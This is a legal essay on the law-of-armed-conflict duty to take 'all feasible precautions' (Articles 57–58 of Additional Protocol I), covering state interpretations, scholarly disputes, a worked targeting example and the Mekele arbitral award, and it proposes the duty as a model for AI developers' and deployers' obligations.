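# Feasible Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict as a Model for Limiting Harm from Civilian AI

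## The duty to take feasible precautions, and the rules it is compared with

Many lawful activities endanger bystanders, and the law has to settle how much the people who carry out each one must do to protect everyone else. In war, they must take "all feasible precautions". An army may attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby could die, but those who plan the attack must first do everything practically possible to avoid those deaths or reduce their number. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out this duty, and Article 58 sets out a companion duty for the side under attack. A duty of the same form could perhaps define what the companies that build and use artificial intelligence (AI) owe to the people their systems may harm, though this is a proposal and not existing law.

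### The law of armed conflict and whom it binds

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how the parties to a war fight it. The United Nations Charter separately governs whether they had a right to go to war. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) factsheet *What is International Humanitarian Law?*, the rules apply equally to all sides, whoever started the fighting. Apart from a few peacetime duties, they apply only during armed conflict.

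Treaties bind only the states that consent to them. About 175 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but some of the most active military powers are not. *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, lists the United States, Iran and Pakistan as having signed in 1977 but not ratified. It does not list Israel, India or Türkiye.

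Customary law fills part of that gap. Its rules arise from "a general practice accepted as law" (ICRC, *Customary IHL*), and many of them bind armed opposition groups as well as states. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) states the general duty of precaution as a customary rule in nearly the treaty's words. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia went further in 2000, holding that Articles 57 and 58 were both custom, partly because no state appeared to contest them (Jensen, 2017, *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas*). However, although Neuman, a retired colonel who once headed the Israeli military's international law department, accepts that custom requires certain precautions, he says their exact scope and phrasing are disputed (2017, *Considering the Principle of Precautions*).

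### How three rules divide the work

Distinction requires that attacks be aimed only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that planners expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. In *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* (2020), the ICRC describes both as "absolute and not subject to feasibility". The third rule, the duty to take precautions, is the only one that varies with what the attacker can do.

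Military courses tend to mention precautions in passing. Neuman would teach them after distinction and before proportionality, because nobody can judge whether the expected harm is excessive until the planners have done what they can to reduce it. For example, a weapons factory in a town is a lawful target under the rule of distinction. Precaution may require the attacker to strike when the factory is not operating, if that is feasible. The planners then estimate how many civilians the strike is still likely to kill and, under the rule of proportionality, compare that remaining harm with the advantage of destroying the factory.

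The duty to take precautions is separate from the rule of proportionality, so a commander who skips an easy precaution breaks Article 57 even if the deaths that follow are few enough to be proportionate. Taking every feasible precaution also does not make a disproportionate attack lawful. Griffiths (2021), a British Army major, argues in *Feasible precautions during urban attacks* that even when heavy explosive weapons are the only possible means of attack in a city, the attack must not take place if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

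### Article 57: the attacker's duties

The article opens with its broadest duty, "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects, meaning homes, schools and anything else that is not a military objective. This duty covers all military operations, including troop movements before any fighting, whereas the duties that follow cover only attacks. Many readers take it for a preamble because its wording is so general. Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that it must create obligations of its own because its scope is wider. On Neuman's reading, those obligations are modest, requiring commanders to keep the effect on civilians in mind and reduce it where feasible, but not to put civilians first when that conflicts with reasonable military requirements.

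Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. Quéguiner stresses that this is not an obligation of result, so a commander can check properly, be wrong, and still have obeyed the law. A commander who is in doubt must get more information before attacking, and a bombing raid on mere suspicion violates distinction outright. According to Neuman, how much checking is enough depends on the amount of doubt, the time a check would take, the danger to civilians if the identification is wrong, and other demands on the same drones. The age of the information also matters. Intelligence about a bunker that took years to build may stay accurate for months or even years, while a report that a senior fighter was in a certain house several days ago needs checking again.

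The third duty concerns weapons and tactics, which the treaty calls means and methods. Planners must take all feasible precautions in choosing them to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. This can affect the hour of the attack, the angle of approach, the size of the bomb and its fuse, since a delay of several milliseconds after impact can reduce the danger from fragments. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges along their length so that a bomb released too early or too late would fall in the river and not on houses.

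Lawyers disagree about whether this duty ever obliges an army to use its most precise weapons. According to Quéguiner, most think it does not, and some object that such an obligation would hold rich armies to a stricter law than poor ones. Quéguiner answers that a duty tied to feasibility already varies with each side's means, and that an army able to take great care should not be excused because its enemy cannot. On this view, a state that owns the most precise weapons must use them whenever practically possible, but no state has to buy them. Neuman gives commanders more discretion, allowing one with a small stock of precise weapons to save it for the attacks that need it most, or for later in a long war.

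The planners must also refrain from launching an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. This restates the proportionality rule as an instruction to the people making the decision.

Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. This duty matters because the people who carry out an attack often did not plan it. Quéguiner describes a tank crew ordered to destroy a bridge, whose driver sees that fleeing civilians have taken shelter underneath. The driver cannot assume that the planners allowed for this, and must at least hold fire until the civilians leave or headquarters confirms the order in light of the new facts. The duty can continue after a weapon is launched. In April 1999, NATO described how a pilot attacking a Yugoslav radar noticed a church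 beside it and steered the weapon, already in flight, into nearby woods.

Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". This exception can cover attacks that depend on surprise. A warning can be ineffective because it is late, vague or out of date. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities on 12 April 1999 that it would attack the Serbian broadcasting tower in Belgrade, but by the time it struck, eleven days later, the threat no longer seemed credible. Civilians who stay after a warning are still protected. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel's justice minister reportedly said that anyone still in the south could be considered a Hezbollah supporter. Quéguiner calls that position legally untenable, and a United Nations commission of inquiry held that the duty to take all feasible precautions continues for civilians who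 remain.

The last of the seven duties applies when several targets would yield a similar military advantage. The attacker must then choose the one whose destruction would endanger civilians least, for example telephone lines far from any town instead of an exchange in the middle of one.

### Article 58: the defender's duties

The side under attack must try to move the civilians it controls away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions, such as building shelters and installing alarm systems. It has to take some of these precautions in peacetime, because a government that has put a munitions depot in a residential district cannot easily move it once a war begins. Switzerland opposed the article imposing these duties most strongly, arguing that its people and its militarily important land are crowded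 into the same valleys.

All of Article 58 applies only "to the maximum extent feasible". Article 51's ban on using civilians to shield military objectives has no such limit. Quéguiner also notes that individuals can be criminally liable for using human shields, but not for breaching Article 58. Jensen thinks the defender's duty is too weak for modern cities because growing urbanisation stretches the feasibility standard until it no longer protects civilians adequately. Jensen would make defenders criminally responsible for failing to take feasible precautions. Even if a defender breaches its duties, the attacker must still meet its own duties towards the civilians affected, including the precautions in Article 57.

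The limiting words differ from one duty to the next, as the text in the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows:

| Duty | Provision | Words that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care | 57(1) | None |
| Verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | "everything feasible" |
| Choose means and methods | 57(2)(a)(ii) | "all feasible precautions" |
| Refrain from excessive attacks | 57(2)(a)(iii) | None |
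| Cancel or suspend | 57(2)(b) | None, once the problem "becomes apparent" |
| Warn | 57(2)(c) | "unless circumstances do not permit" |
| Choose the less harmful target | 57(3) | "When a choice is possible" |
| Protect one's own civilians | 58 | "to the maximum extent feasible" |
| Do not use human shields | 51(7) | None |

Only two of the attacker's seven duties include the word "feasible". The duty of constant care has no limiting words, but Neuman treats it as relative to the circumstances, so the only absolute duties in Article 57 are those to refrain and to cancel. The article's fourth paragraph instead requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. The *Tallinn Manual*, a handbook on how international law applies to cyber operations, treats that as a different standard from feasibility.

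### Four rival standards

Civilian law has other ways of fixing how much protection an actor owes.

Reasonable care, the negligence standard, requires the precautions a reasonable person would take in the same position. It can require less than a feasibility standard, because a reasonable person may leave out a precaution that is practically possible.

The gross disproportion test is a British rule that explicitly weighs the cost of a safety measure against the risk it removes. It favours safety, because an employer or other duty-holder may omit the measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

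A sufficiency standard requires an actor to take enough measures to reach a stated level of safety, or not to act. An actor who does everything possible and still falls short of that level has met a feasibility standard but not a sufficiency standard.

Strict liability makes an actor responsible for the harm it causes, no matter how much care it took. According to Quéguiner, however, a state is responsible under Article 57 for negligence but not for a mistake it made despite taking all feasible precautions.

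The distinctions between these rules are less clear in practice than in theory. Neuman and Griffiths both explain the military duty in terms of what a reasonable commander would do, which brings it close to ordinary negligence. If "everything feasible" in practice means only what a reasonable person in the field would have done, a civilian version may add little to the negligence law that companies already face.

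### Who would owe the duty in civilian AI

Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and states have disagreed about how far down the ranks that extends. Switzerland entered a reservation confining the main duties to commanders at battalion level and above. Neuman rejects such limits and places the duty on anyone with the authority and practical ability to take a given precaution, which can include a soldier on the ground. Quéguiner holds an intelligence service responsible for unreliable information and a commander responsible for a bad decision based on good information.

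If authority and practical capability determined who holds the duty, two duty-holders in civilian AI would be fairly easy to identify. The developer, the company that trains an AI model or builds an AI system, decides how to test it and which safeguards to build in. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides which tasks to give it, which accounts and files it can reach, and who watches it.

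An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages, is a harder case because it is not a legal person and cannot pay damages or stand trial. A duty "on the agent" is therefore shorthand for a duty on the developer and the deployer to build and configure it so that it checks before deleting a file, for example, and stops if it finds that the file belongs to somebody else. The agent's place in the chain is still a lot like the tank driver's, since it may have information when it acts that nobody had when planning the task. This makes the duty to cancel or suspend one of the more promising parts of Article 57 to copy.

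The defender has no obvious counterpart in civilian AI. Most people whom an AI system might harm are not its developer's opponents and control nothing that affects the risk. The nearest match may be an organisation that holds other people's records and can keep backups or separate its test systems from its live ones.

Using the duty as a model means borrowing its structure without applying the law of war to civilian life. The law permits an activity that foreseeably endangers outsiders, imposes an open-ended duty to do whatever is practically possible about the danger, and firmly prohibits some conduct even when no further precaution is possible. Copying only the open-ended duty would produce a weaker rule than the one that binds armies, because a duty to do everything feasible never requires an actor to stop.

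Quéguiner distinguishes between a duty to use the precise weapons an army already has and a duty to acquire them. This distinction is harder to apply to AI developers, because they make many of their own safeguards. A company can also usually postpone a launch, whereas an army that waits for a better moment may lose a battle or its own soldiers. If commercial urgency deserves less weight than military necessity, the duty should demand more of AI developers than of armies.

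## What "feasible" means in the treaty and to the states bound by it

How much Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an army to do to protect civilians depends largely on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. The delegates who negotiated the treaty between 1974 and 1977 compromised on the text but could not agree on a definition. According to Griffiths, they took a long time over Article 57 because some wanted to keep their freedom to take necessary military action, while others saw a chance to restrain the great powers.

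When they explained their votes, Turkey, Germany, Italy and the United States all described feasibility as a balance between humanitarian considerations and the success of military operations. India, in its own explanation, noted that the rules did not oblige an attacker to take precautions beyond its capabilities. Janina Dill, a political scientist at Oxford, finds another motive in the negotiating records. Her paper *Do attackers have a legal duty of care?* (2019) reports that the drafters worried attackers would be held responsible for battlefield outcomes they could barely control.

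### The formula states adopted

Belgium, Canada and the United Kingdom later declared, on ratifying the treaty, that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. France and Spain used similar wording, and Spain applied it to six articles of the treaty, including 57 and 58. The same definition appears in two protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons and the protocol on mines as amended in 1996. The definition is therefore treaty law for those weapons, while for Article 57 it is an interpretation that states have declared.

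This definition is widely accepted. The Yugoslavia tribunal treated it as the established position of states in its Galić judgment, and a study group of 26 specialists endorsed it in the International Law Association's *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017). However, the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty criticised it as "too broad".

In the formula, "practically possible" suggests a factual question about whether the unit could have taken the precaution. But the reference to humanitarian and military considerations adds a value judgement, so a commander can call a precaution infeasible even though the unit could physically have carried it out. Most disputes about feasibility concern that judgement.

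### The British and American lists of factors

The mines protocol lists four circumstances for commanders to consider: the effect of the mines on local civilians, protective measures such as fences and warning signs, the available alternatives, and the military need for the minefield. The British and American military manuals have lists for attacks in general:

| Subject | British manual (2004) | US manual (2015 edition) |
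|---|---|---|
| Military purpose | Importance of the target and urgency of the situation | Effect of the precaution on the mission |
| Own side's safety | Risk to own troops under each option | Risk to own forces, and other security risks |
| Civilians | How close they are, whether buildings are inhabited, whether the attack could release hazardous substances | How likely the precaution is to help them, and how much |
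| Resources | Available weapons, with their range, accuracy and blast radius | Cost in time, resources or money |
| Information | What the target is, and what the enemy uses or will use it for | Not listed |
| Conditions | Terrain, weather, night or day | Not listed |
| Later options | Not listed | Whether the precaution rules out other courses of action |

The British list mostly describes the attack, so a commander using it would collect facts about the target and its surroundings. The US list describes the benefits and drawbacks of a single precaution. That makes it more useful for deciding whether to take the precaution, but four of its five entries are possible reasons not to. Neither list weights the factors.

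The 2015 US manual also described the standard as "one of due regard or diligence" rather than an absolute requirement to do everything possible. It added that the law clearly prohibits "wanton disregard" for civilian casualties. The International Law Association group thought this addition almost pointless, because someone who wantonly disregards civilians has taken no precautions at all.

The US Department of Defense revised the manual twice in 2016 and again in July 2023. In Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision*, law professor Marty Lederman welcomed the much fuller discussion of precautions in the December 2016 revision but objected that it still placed them under proportionality when they are a separate rule.

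The 2023 revision brought the US text closer to the international formula. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) describes two significant changes of substance, one to the section on assessing information before an attack and the other a new section on verifying targets. The general list of factors was not among them. The new section defines feasible precautions in nearly the same words as the British declaration, and gives examples:

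- reviewing how reliable the intelligence is
- comparing the location with lists of protected sites
- re-examining targets that commanders approved some time ago
- gathering more information, for instance by drone
- confirming during the attack that this is the intended target
- sending a message, such as an order to a ship to stop, and observing the response

The revised US manual still requires only "feasible precautions", while the treaty requires "all feasible precautions". Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, had complained in February 2023 that omitting "all" dangerously lowers the standard. The omission could matter in practice, since a commander who has taken two sensible precautions and ignored a third has taken feasible precautions, but not all of them. The revised manual also states that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance",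 including in high-intensity conflict.

### Whether money counts

The US list of what can make a precaution infeasible includes financial cost. The study group disagreed, adopting the view of Michael Schmitt, one of its members, that the law gives no basis for counting expense. On this view, once an army has bought equipment and issued it to its forces, they must use it if it is available, makes military sense and will reduce harm to civilians. The group also worried that an army could easily invoke financial reasons to manipulate the duty, because such reasons are abstract and remote from the battlefield.

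Like Neuman, the group would let a commander save scarce munitions for a later attack in which they would do more good. The commander holds back a precise bomb today so that it can be used next week, perhaps to protect other civilians. An army that only wants to save money has no such reason.

This keeps money out of decisions in the field, but money still affects what the duty requires. No state has to buy better equipment, so a government's budget determines much of what its commanders can do. The group's position is easiest to defend for a force that already has the equipment, and it offers little guidance on a force whose government chose not to buy it.

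### How much risk soldiers must accept

Everyone in the study group accepted that commanders may consider the safety of their own forces when deciding whether a precaution is feasible. The group added that the safety of those forces is only one factor and does not automatically override the interests of civilians, because the accepted definition makes humanitarian considerations as relevant as military ones.

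That leaves open how much risk soldiers must accept, and the British manual describes the law as unclear on this point. Among the scholars Dill cites, Yoram Dinstein holds that attackers need not sustain unnecessary losses merely to spare enemy civilians. Adil Haque holds that soldiers must accept whatever risk is necessary to reach the required level of certainty about a target. David Luban takes a position between the two, comparing how much a precaution would increase the risk to soldiers with how much it would reduce the risk to civilians.

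The original 2015 US manual went further than Dinstein. Under it, a precaution was not feasible if the commander determined that it would increase the risk of mission failure or of harm to the commander's own forces. Haque criticized this rule in Just Security's *DOD’s Unbalanced Stance on Precautions Against Harming Civilians*, using the case of an insurgent leader asleep at home with five young children. A missile would certainly kill all six without putting any soldier at risk. A night raid would certainly kill the leader and spare the children, but with a small chance that the leader would wake and attack a soldier first. In a second version, the small chance is that the leader escapes. Haque assumes for the sake of argument that the children's deaths would be proportionate, so only the duty to take precautions could save them. Under the 2015 rule, the commander could order the missile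 strike without weighing the small added risk of the raid against the certain deaths of the children.

Haque's objection is persuasive, partly because the sentence fits badly with the manual's own list. If any added risk makes a precaution infeasible, it is unclear why commanders should consider how much the precaution would help civilians. Haque also points out that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had read the duty to warn differently, requiring a warning when the reduction in civilian harm outweighs the loss of effectiveness. Harvard University's manual on air and missile warfare likewise concludes that attackers have to accept some risks for humanitarian reasons. In its passage on assessing targets, the 2023 US text lists the risk to civilians from a mistaken decision alongside the risk to friendly forces. The serious disagreement is therefore about how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'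 lives, and no source gives a ratio.

### Whether armies must buy or use better equipment

The study group reached a position on precise weapons close to Quéguiner's, though it reasoned more cautiously. It found no duty to acquire any particular technology and no general duty to use the most precise weapon on every occasion. A guided 1,000-pound bomb, for example, can do more damage than an unguided 250-pound one. However, the group considered it compulsory to use a guided weapon when doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian casualties. If only a guided weapon could keep an attack from being indiscriminate or disproportionate, the attacker must use one or call off the attack.

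Danielle Infeld, who wrote about precision weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, took the opposing view that the law restricts what an army may attack but not which weapon it uses, provided the result is proportionate. Quéguiner replies that this reduces the choice of weapons to a question of proportionality and makes Article 57's separate duty redundant. Another objection is that states would stop developing expensive precise weapons if owning them brought stricter obligations. Quéguiner doubts this, because armies want these weapons mainly for their military benefits.

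The dispute extends to drones, satellites and other means of gathering information. Dill reports a minority view that armies must obtain the best available reconnaissance technology, and Schmitt's view that an attacker need not always use the technology it has. The study group read "everything feasible to verify" as requiring the greatest possible use of available sensors. It accepted some reasons for holding them back, such as to preserve surprise, save a drone needed for future missions, watch other targets, or avoid overloading the commander with information.

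An army without drones still has to look for another way to check. Griffiths gives the example of sending ground troops to scout. The standard also rises as an army's equipment improves. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* describes the meaning of "feasible" as keeping pace with new methods of gathering and combining information.

Sometimes a precaution is impossible only because of the actor's own earlier choices. The rule on buying weapons allows much of this self-created infeasibility. But Griffiths says that feasibility depends partly on prior planning to put troops in the best position to avoid civilian harm. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. These statements suggest that an army may lack expensive equipment but may not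 neglect basic preparation and then plead that it had no way to check, though neither source draws a precise line between the two.

### Whether "feasible" differs from "reasonable"

Article 57 uses "reasonable" only for operations at sea and in the air. The ICRC commentary describes that standard as "a little less far-reaching" than taking all feasible precautions. Dill treats the contrast as evidence that the drafters deliberately chose "feasible" for the other duties.

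The study group thought the distinction matters little today. It found that customary law now requires all feasible precautions on land, at sea and in the air. It also agreed with some of the experts behind the 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, who thought the distinction too fine to matter in operations because under either word the attacker must do what is both technically possible and militarily feasible. The group noted that the manual's second edition dropped the discussion.

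Part of the confusion comes from two different uses of "reasonable". A rule could require only reasonable precautions, much as negligence law requires reasonable care, or it could require every feasible precaution and use the reasonable commander only to test whether this commander judched correctly what was feasible. Dill reads Article 57 in the second way, so the attacker must take every verification step that a reasonable observer would consider feasible. On this reading, if a further drone flight would have taken ten minutes and harmed nothing, a commander who skipped it could not argue in defence that many sensible officers would have done the same.

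The study group's own test is whether a reasonable commander in the same situation would have made the same assessment of feasibility. This test is compatible with Dill's reading. It keeps the duty stricter than ordinary negligence only if tribunals and military lawyers ask which precautions were possible before considering what commanders normally do.

### Judging by what was known at the time

The study group held that feasibility must be judged from the commander's position before the attack and, if possible, during it. A careless strike can therefore be unlawful even if it kills no civilians. The United Kingdom's declaration on ratification refers to a commander's assessment of information from all sources "reasonably available" at the time.

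Without those last words, the test would cover only what the commander actually knew, and an officer who asked fewer questions would have less to answer for. The group's factors for verification also include past errors in identifying similar targets from similar sources. An army that has twice mistaken farmers for fighters from their daily movements should therefore require better evidence the third time.

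The 2023 text of the US manual requires commanders to believe in good faith that the target is a military one. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risks to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but speculation is not enough. In its example, a man cannot be targeted merely because he is of military age.

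A good-faith test makes sense for someone deciding under fire, but it protects civilians only as well as the checks made beforehand. An honest commander with poor intelligence can believe something false, so it matters who has to justify a check that wasn't made.

### Precaution as the rule and infeasibility as the exception

The study group argued that Article 57 creates a presumption in favour of taking precautions, because the article begins with a general duty of constant care and has a humanitarian purpose. In the group's view, an attacker who omits a precaution must show that it was not feasible. Commanders may dispense with precautions only "in exceptional cases".

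The duty to warn, for example, applies "unless circumstances do not permit". The group expected that an army would quite rarely be unable to give any warning. Soldiers can shout or use a bullhorn, and an aircraft can fly low over a town before it attacks. An attacker that cannot give a better warning must still give a crude one like these. The need for surprise can justify giving no warning, but almost any warning puts the attacker at some disadvantage, so if any loss of initiative were enough, the duty would almost never apply.

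The wording supports the group's presumption more clearly for warnings than for the other precautions, because "unless" in the warning rule introduces an exception. In "do everything feasible", the limit is part of the duty itself, so a lawyer for the attacker could argue that the army never owed an infeasible step and has no exception to prove. The text doesn't mention a burden of proof, so the group's presumption is best understood as an inference from the article's structure and purpose.

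Requiring the attacker to give reasons still has a practical advantage, because it puts the burden on the side that has the information. The attacker usually knows which drones were free, what the intelligence reports contained and why the planners rejected another route, while the people under attack know none of this.

The group also tried to make commanders want to comply. Commanders have a military reason to verify targets, since ammunition and aircraft are limited and attacking the wrong building wastes them. But officers who see verification only as a favour to civilians will be quick to judge it infeasible. The group hoped that if armies taught verification as part of fighting effectively, commanders would skip it only for genuine military reasons.

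### When everything feasible is not enough

A presumption in favour of precautions does not settle what happens when a commander has taken all of them and is still unsure. Dill begins by distinguishing between avoiding a forbidden result and trying hard enough to avoid it. The rule of distinction states the forbidden result, and a further duty has to determine how much effort an attacker must make to verify that the target is not civilian.

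That further duty could be what Dill calls a duty of care, a sufficiency standard. The attacker would have to do enough to satisfy a reasonable observer that the target is military. If the observer would still not be confident, the attacker could not fire. Dill thinks civilians need such a rule for two reasons. The law of armed conflict is meant to both permit fighting and protect civilians, and without a minimum level of care the first aim can defeat the second. Soldiers also have strong incentives to skip checks, because making another one may get them killed.

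Article 57 instead requires attackers to do everything feasible. This can demand more than a sufficiency standard, for example when an attacker has already done enough to be confident but could easily do more. Dill considers that difference unimportant in practice. The more serious problem arises when an attacker has done everything feasible and still lacks enough information to establish that the target is military. Dill argues that Article 57 sets no minimum level of knowledge that an attacker must reach before firing.

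Dill concludes that Article 50(1) creates a sufficiency standard for persons, because it provides that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. For objects, such as buildings and vehicles, Dill concludes that the treaty still permits an attack after all feasible checks have failed to resolve the doubt. Dill accepts that the treaty's declared purpose of protecting civilians from the dangers of military operations supports reading such a standard into Article 57 as well. But if Article 57 already prohibited attacks in cases of doubt, Article 50(1) would be redundant.

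Dill qualifies this conclusion in a footnote. Article 52(3) presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is not in military use. That closes the gap for objects that would be military targets only because of how the enemy uses them, but not when the doubt concerns an object's nature, location or intended future use. The gap is therefore narrower than the contrast between persons and objects suggests, and does not include most homes.

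Article 57 does not set a maximum number of expected civilian deaths either; it requires an attacker to reduce them as far as feasible. Dill argues that the rule of proportionality cannot provide the limit it should, because it requires commanders to compare civilian lives with military advantage without giving them a common measure. In research that Dill cites, people agreed only about easy cases, and even those with military expertise disagreed widely about most of the others.

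Even so, Dill has reservations about a duty of care for every soldier, because it would require someone who is exhausted, frightened and poorly informed to work out what a calm observer would consider sufficient. This is easier for senior commanders, who are further from the fighting and have more freedom to decide. It would be easier still for an AI company deciding in an office whether to release a product, so this reason for preferring "feasible" to "sufficient" does not apply well to civilian life.

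### The study group's contrary position

The study group stated the opposite rule two years before Dill's article. It said that if an attacker lacks the resources or capacity to ascertain that the proposed target is a military objective, "the attack must not take place". Quéguiner agrees that a commander must be convinced, on all the available information, that the target is military before attacking. For Dill, a lack of capacity limits what Article 57 demands of the attacker, whereas the study group would excuse the attacker from a particular check but not from having to know what the target is.

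The group did not explain in detail how it drew this result from the word "feasible". Its best support is probably the rule of distinction, since the group describes verification as the procedure that puts that rule into practice. An attacker who cannot tell whether a building is military can hardly claim to be directing the attack only at military objectives.

Dill's point about redundancy is also weaker than it appears, because Additional Protocol I often repeats itself. The ban on disproportionate attacks appears in both Article 51 and Article 57, and the ICRC commentary, which Dill quotes, describes Article 57 as reaffirming rules that other articles already contain. An overlap between Articles 50 and 57 is therefore weak evidence that the drafters meant them to do different things. Dill is right that Article 57 on its own contains no stopping point, but the study group has the better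 case when the article is read with the rest of the treaty.

The United States takes a third position. In its 2015 manual, the Department of Defense denied that customary law presumes anyone or anything to be civilian, and warned that such a presumption might demand unrealistic certainty and encourage defenders to mix military and civilian objects. In 2023 the department reversed this and recognised a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. But the revised manual also lets commanders attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce civilian harm. Voss (2023) observed in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* that the changes are significant but create confusion about how to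 implement them. A commander who must presume that a building is civilian, but may attack it despite some doubt, needs to know how much doubt is allowed.

### One strike under each reading

Suppose an army finds a new steel shed beside a railway. Its planners think there is a 60% chance the shed is a purpose-built rocket store and a 40% chance it is a farm cooperative's grain store, with two watchmen inside at night. They send a drone to look for military trucks. They estimate that trucks would appear on 90% of nights if the shed is a rocket store and on 30% if it is a grain store, because convoys also stop along that road.

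Out of 100 sheds like this one, 60 would be rocket stores, and 54 of those would have trucks outside. The other 40 would be grain stores, and 12 of those would have trucks. The drone has detected trucks outside this shed, so the chance that it is military is 54 out of 66, or about 82%, which leaves about 18% doubt.

Now suppose a patrol could look inside and settle the question, with a 2% chance that one soldier would die. Under the 2015 American sentence, the patrol is not feasible, because it adds to the soldiers' risk. Luban's comparison favors sending the patrol, because a strike without it would kill an average of 0.36 watchmen (18% of two), while the patrol would lose an average of 0.02 soldiers. The study group would probably also require the patrol, since it treats soldiers' safety as one factor among several. Once the patrol reports back, no doubt remains, and Dill and the study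 group would give the same answer.

They differ only if the patrol cannot go. Suppose a flood has cut the road, no other drone is free, and the rockets, if there are any, will be gone by morning. The planners have done everything feasible and the doubt is still 18%. The table assumes that a reasonable observer would not be confident at that level, and adds two variations in which the doubt is the same size but concerns something else:

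| What is in doubt | Dill's reading | International Law Association group | US manual (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the new shed is a rocket store or a grain store | Attack permitted | Attack forbidden | Permitted if the commander's good-faith belief is reasonable |
| Whether a known grain store now holds rockets | Forbidden by Article 52(3) | Forbidden | Same test |
| Whether a man outside the shed is a fighter | Forbidden by Article 50(1) | Forbidden | Same test |

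The rule of proportionality might not prohibit the attack on the shed, because a commander could well decide that an average of 0.36 civilian deaths is not excessive in relation to a store of rockets. Yet if the army carried out 100 strikes on the same evidence, it would hit about 18 grain stores and kill about 36 watchmen. On Dill's reading, it could do this without breaching its duty to verify.

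The study group's reading prevents those deaths but leaves about 82 rocket stores intact. The reading also depends on what "ascertaining" requires. It cannot require absolute certainty, because attackers almost never have it. The group would presumably allow the strike if the doubt about the shed were 2%, but its report gives no figure between 2% and 18% at which the answer changes. Lederman and two colleagues suggested that, at a minimum, the presumption of civilian status should apply when an officer is not "fairly confident" that a person is a lawful target, but some officers would be fairly confident at 82%.

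Schmitt and Schauss argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that no single threshold fits every attack. That is plausible for the shed, because a commander might reasonably accept more doubt if the rockets were about to hit a town than if they were awaiting shipment. But a sliding threshold gives the most latitude to the attacker who feels the greatest urgency, who is also the most likely to have skipped a check.

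## What courts and claims commissions have decided

Few strikes reach a judge, and the judges who have considered wartime precautions usually lacked the attacker's intelligence reports, orders and flight records, so much of their reasoning is about what they may infer without them. Of the main rulings, only an arbitral award on the bombing of an Ethiopian town is based directly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The others apply criminal law, human rights law or the rule of distinction, and consider precautions as part of that analysis.

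### The bombing of Mekele

Ethiopia and Eritrea fought a border war from 1998 to 2000, then agreed to have a commission in The Hague decide their claims against each other. The Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2004) covers, among other events, Eritrea's air strikes on Mekele, in northern Ethiopia, on the afternoon of 5 June 1998. Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to the town, where the airport housed military planes. The first strafed the airport, and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. At about 5 p.m. the third dropped cluster bombs around the Ayder School, on the other side of town and about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia counted 53 dead, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 wounded.

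Eritrea admitted that the third aircraft had hit the neighbourhood, called it an accident, and denied that the fourth had bombed there. The Commission found that the fourth had hit the same neighbourhood an hour later. It relied on video, hospital records, a Reuters report from that day, and witnesses, including one who saw the first bombing and was injured in the second.

Ethiopia argued that two aircraft programmed for two different targets could hardly have hit the same school district by mistake. The Commission agreed that this was unlikely but did not accept that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. Eritrea had good reason to spend its few aircraft on Ethiopia's stronger air force, and nothing to gain from starting an exchange of attacks on towns. Its crews were also new to these weapons. Someone could have loaded the same wrong data into both computers, or the fourth pilot could have aimed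 at the smoke from the third pilot's bombs.

That left Article 57, which the Commission applied as customary law. It did not question Eritrea's choice of the airport as a target or cluster bombs as the weapon, and it agreed that Eritrea had to use some inexperienced pilots and ground crew because it had very few others. But two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their intended targets. The Commission thought this clearly indicated "a lack of essential care", and that Eritrea had made matters worse by doing nothing to prevent a repetition. The deputy commander of Eritrea's air force testified that he had questioned only the third pilot, who told him he had hit his target. He did not question the fourth pilot or have either aircraft inspected, and the Commission saw no evidence that training had changed.

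Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots and supplied no evidence from them. The Commission said it could not determine why the bombs had hit Ayder, and that Eritrea had or could obtain all the information critical to that question. It therefore drew adverse inferences, meaning it counted the missing evidence against Eritrea. Those inferences reinforced its conclusion that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions, and it held Eritrea liable for the deaths, injuries and damage.

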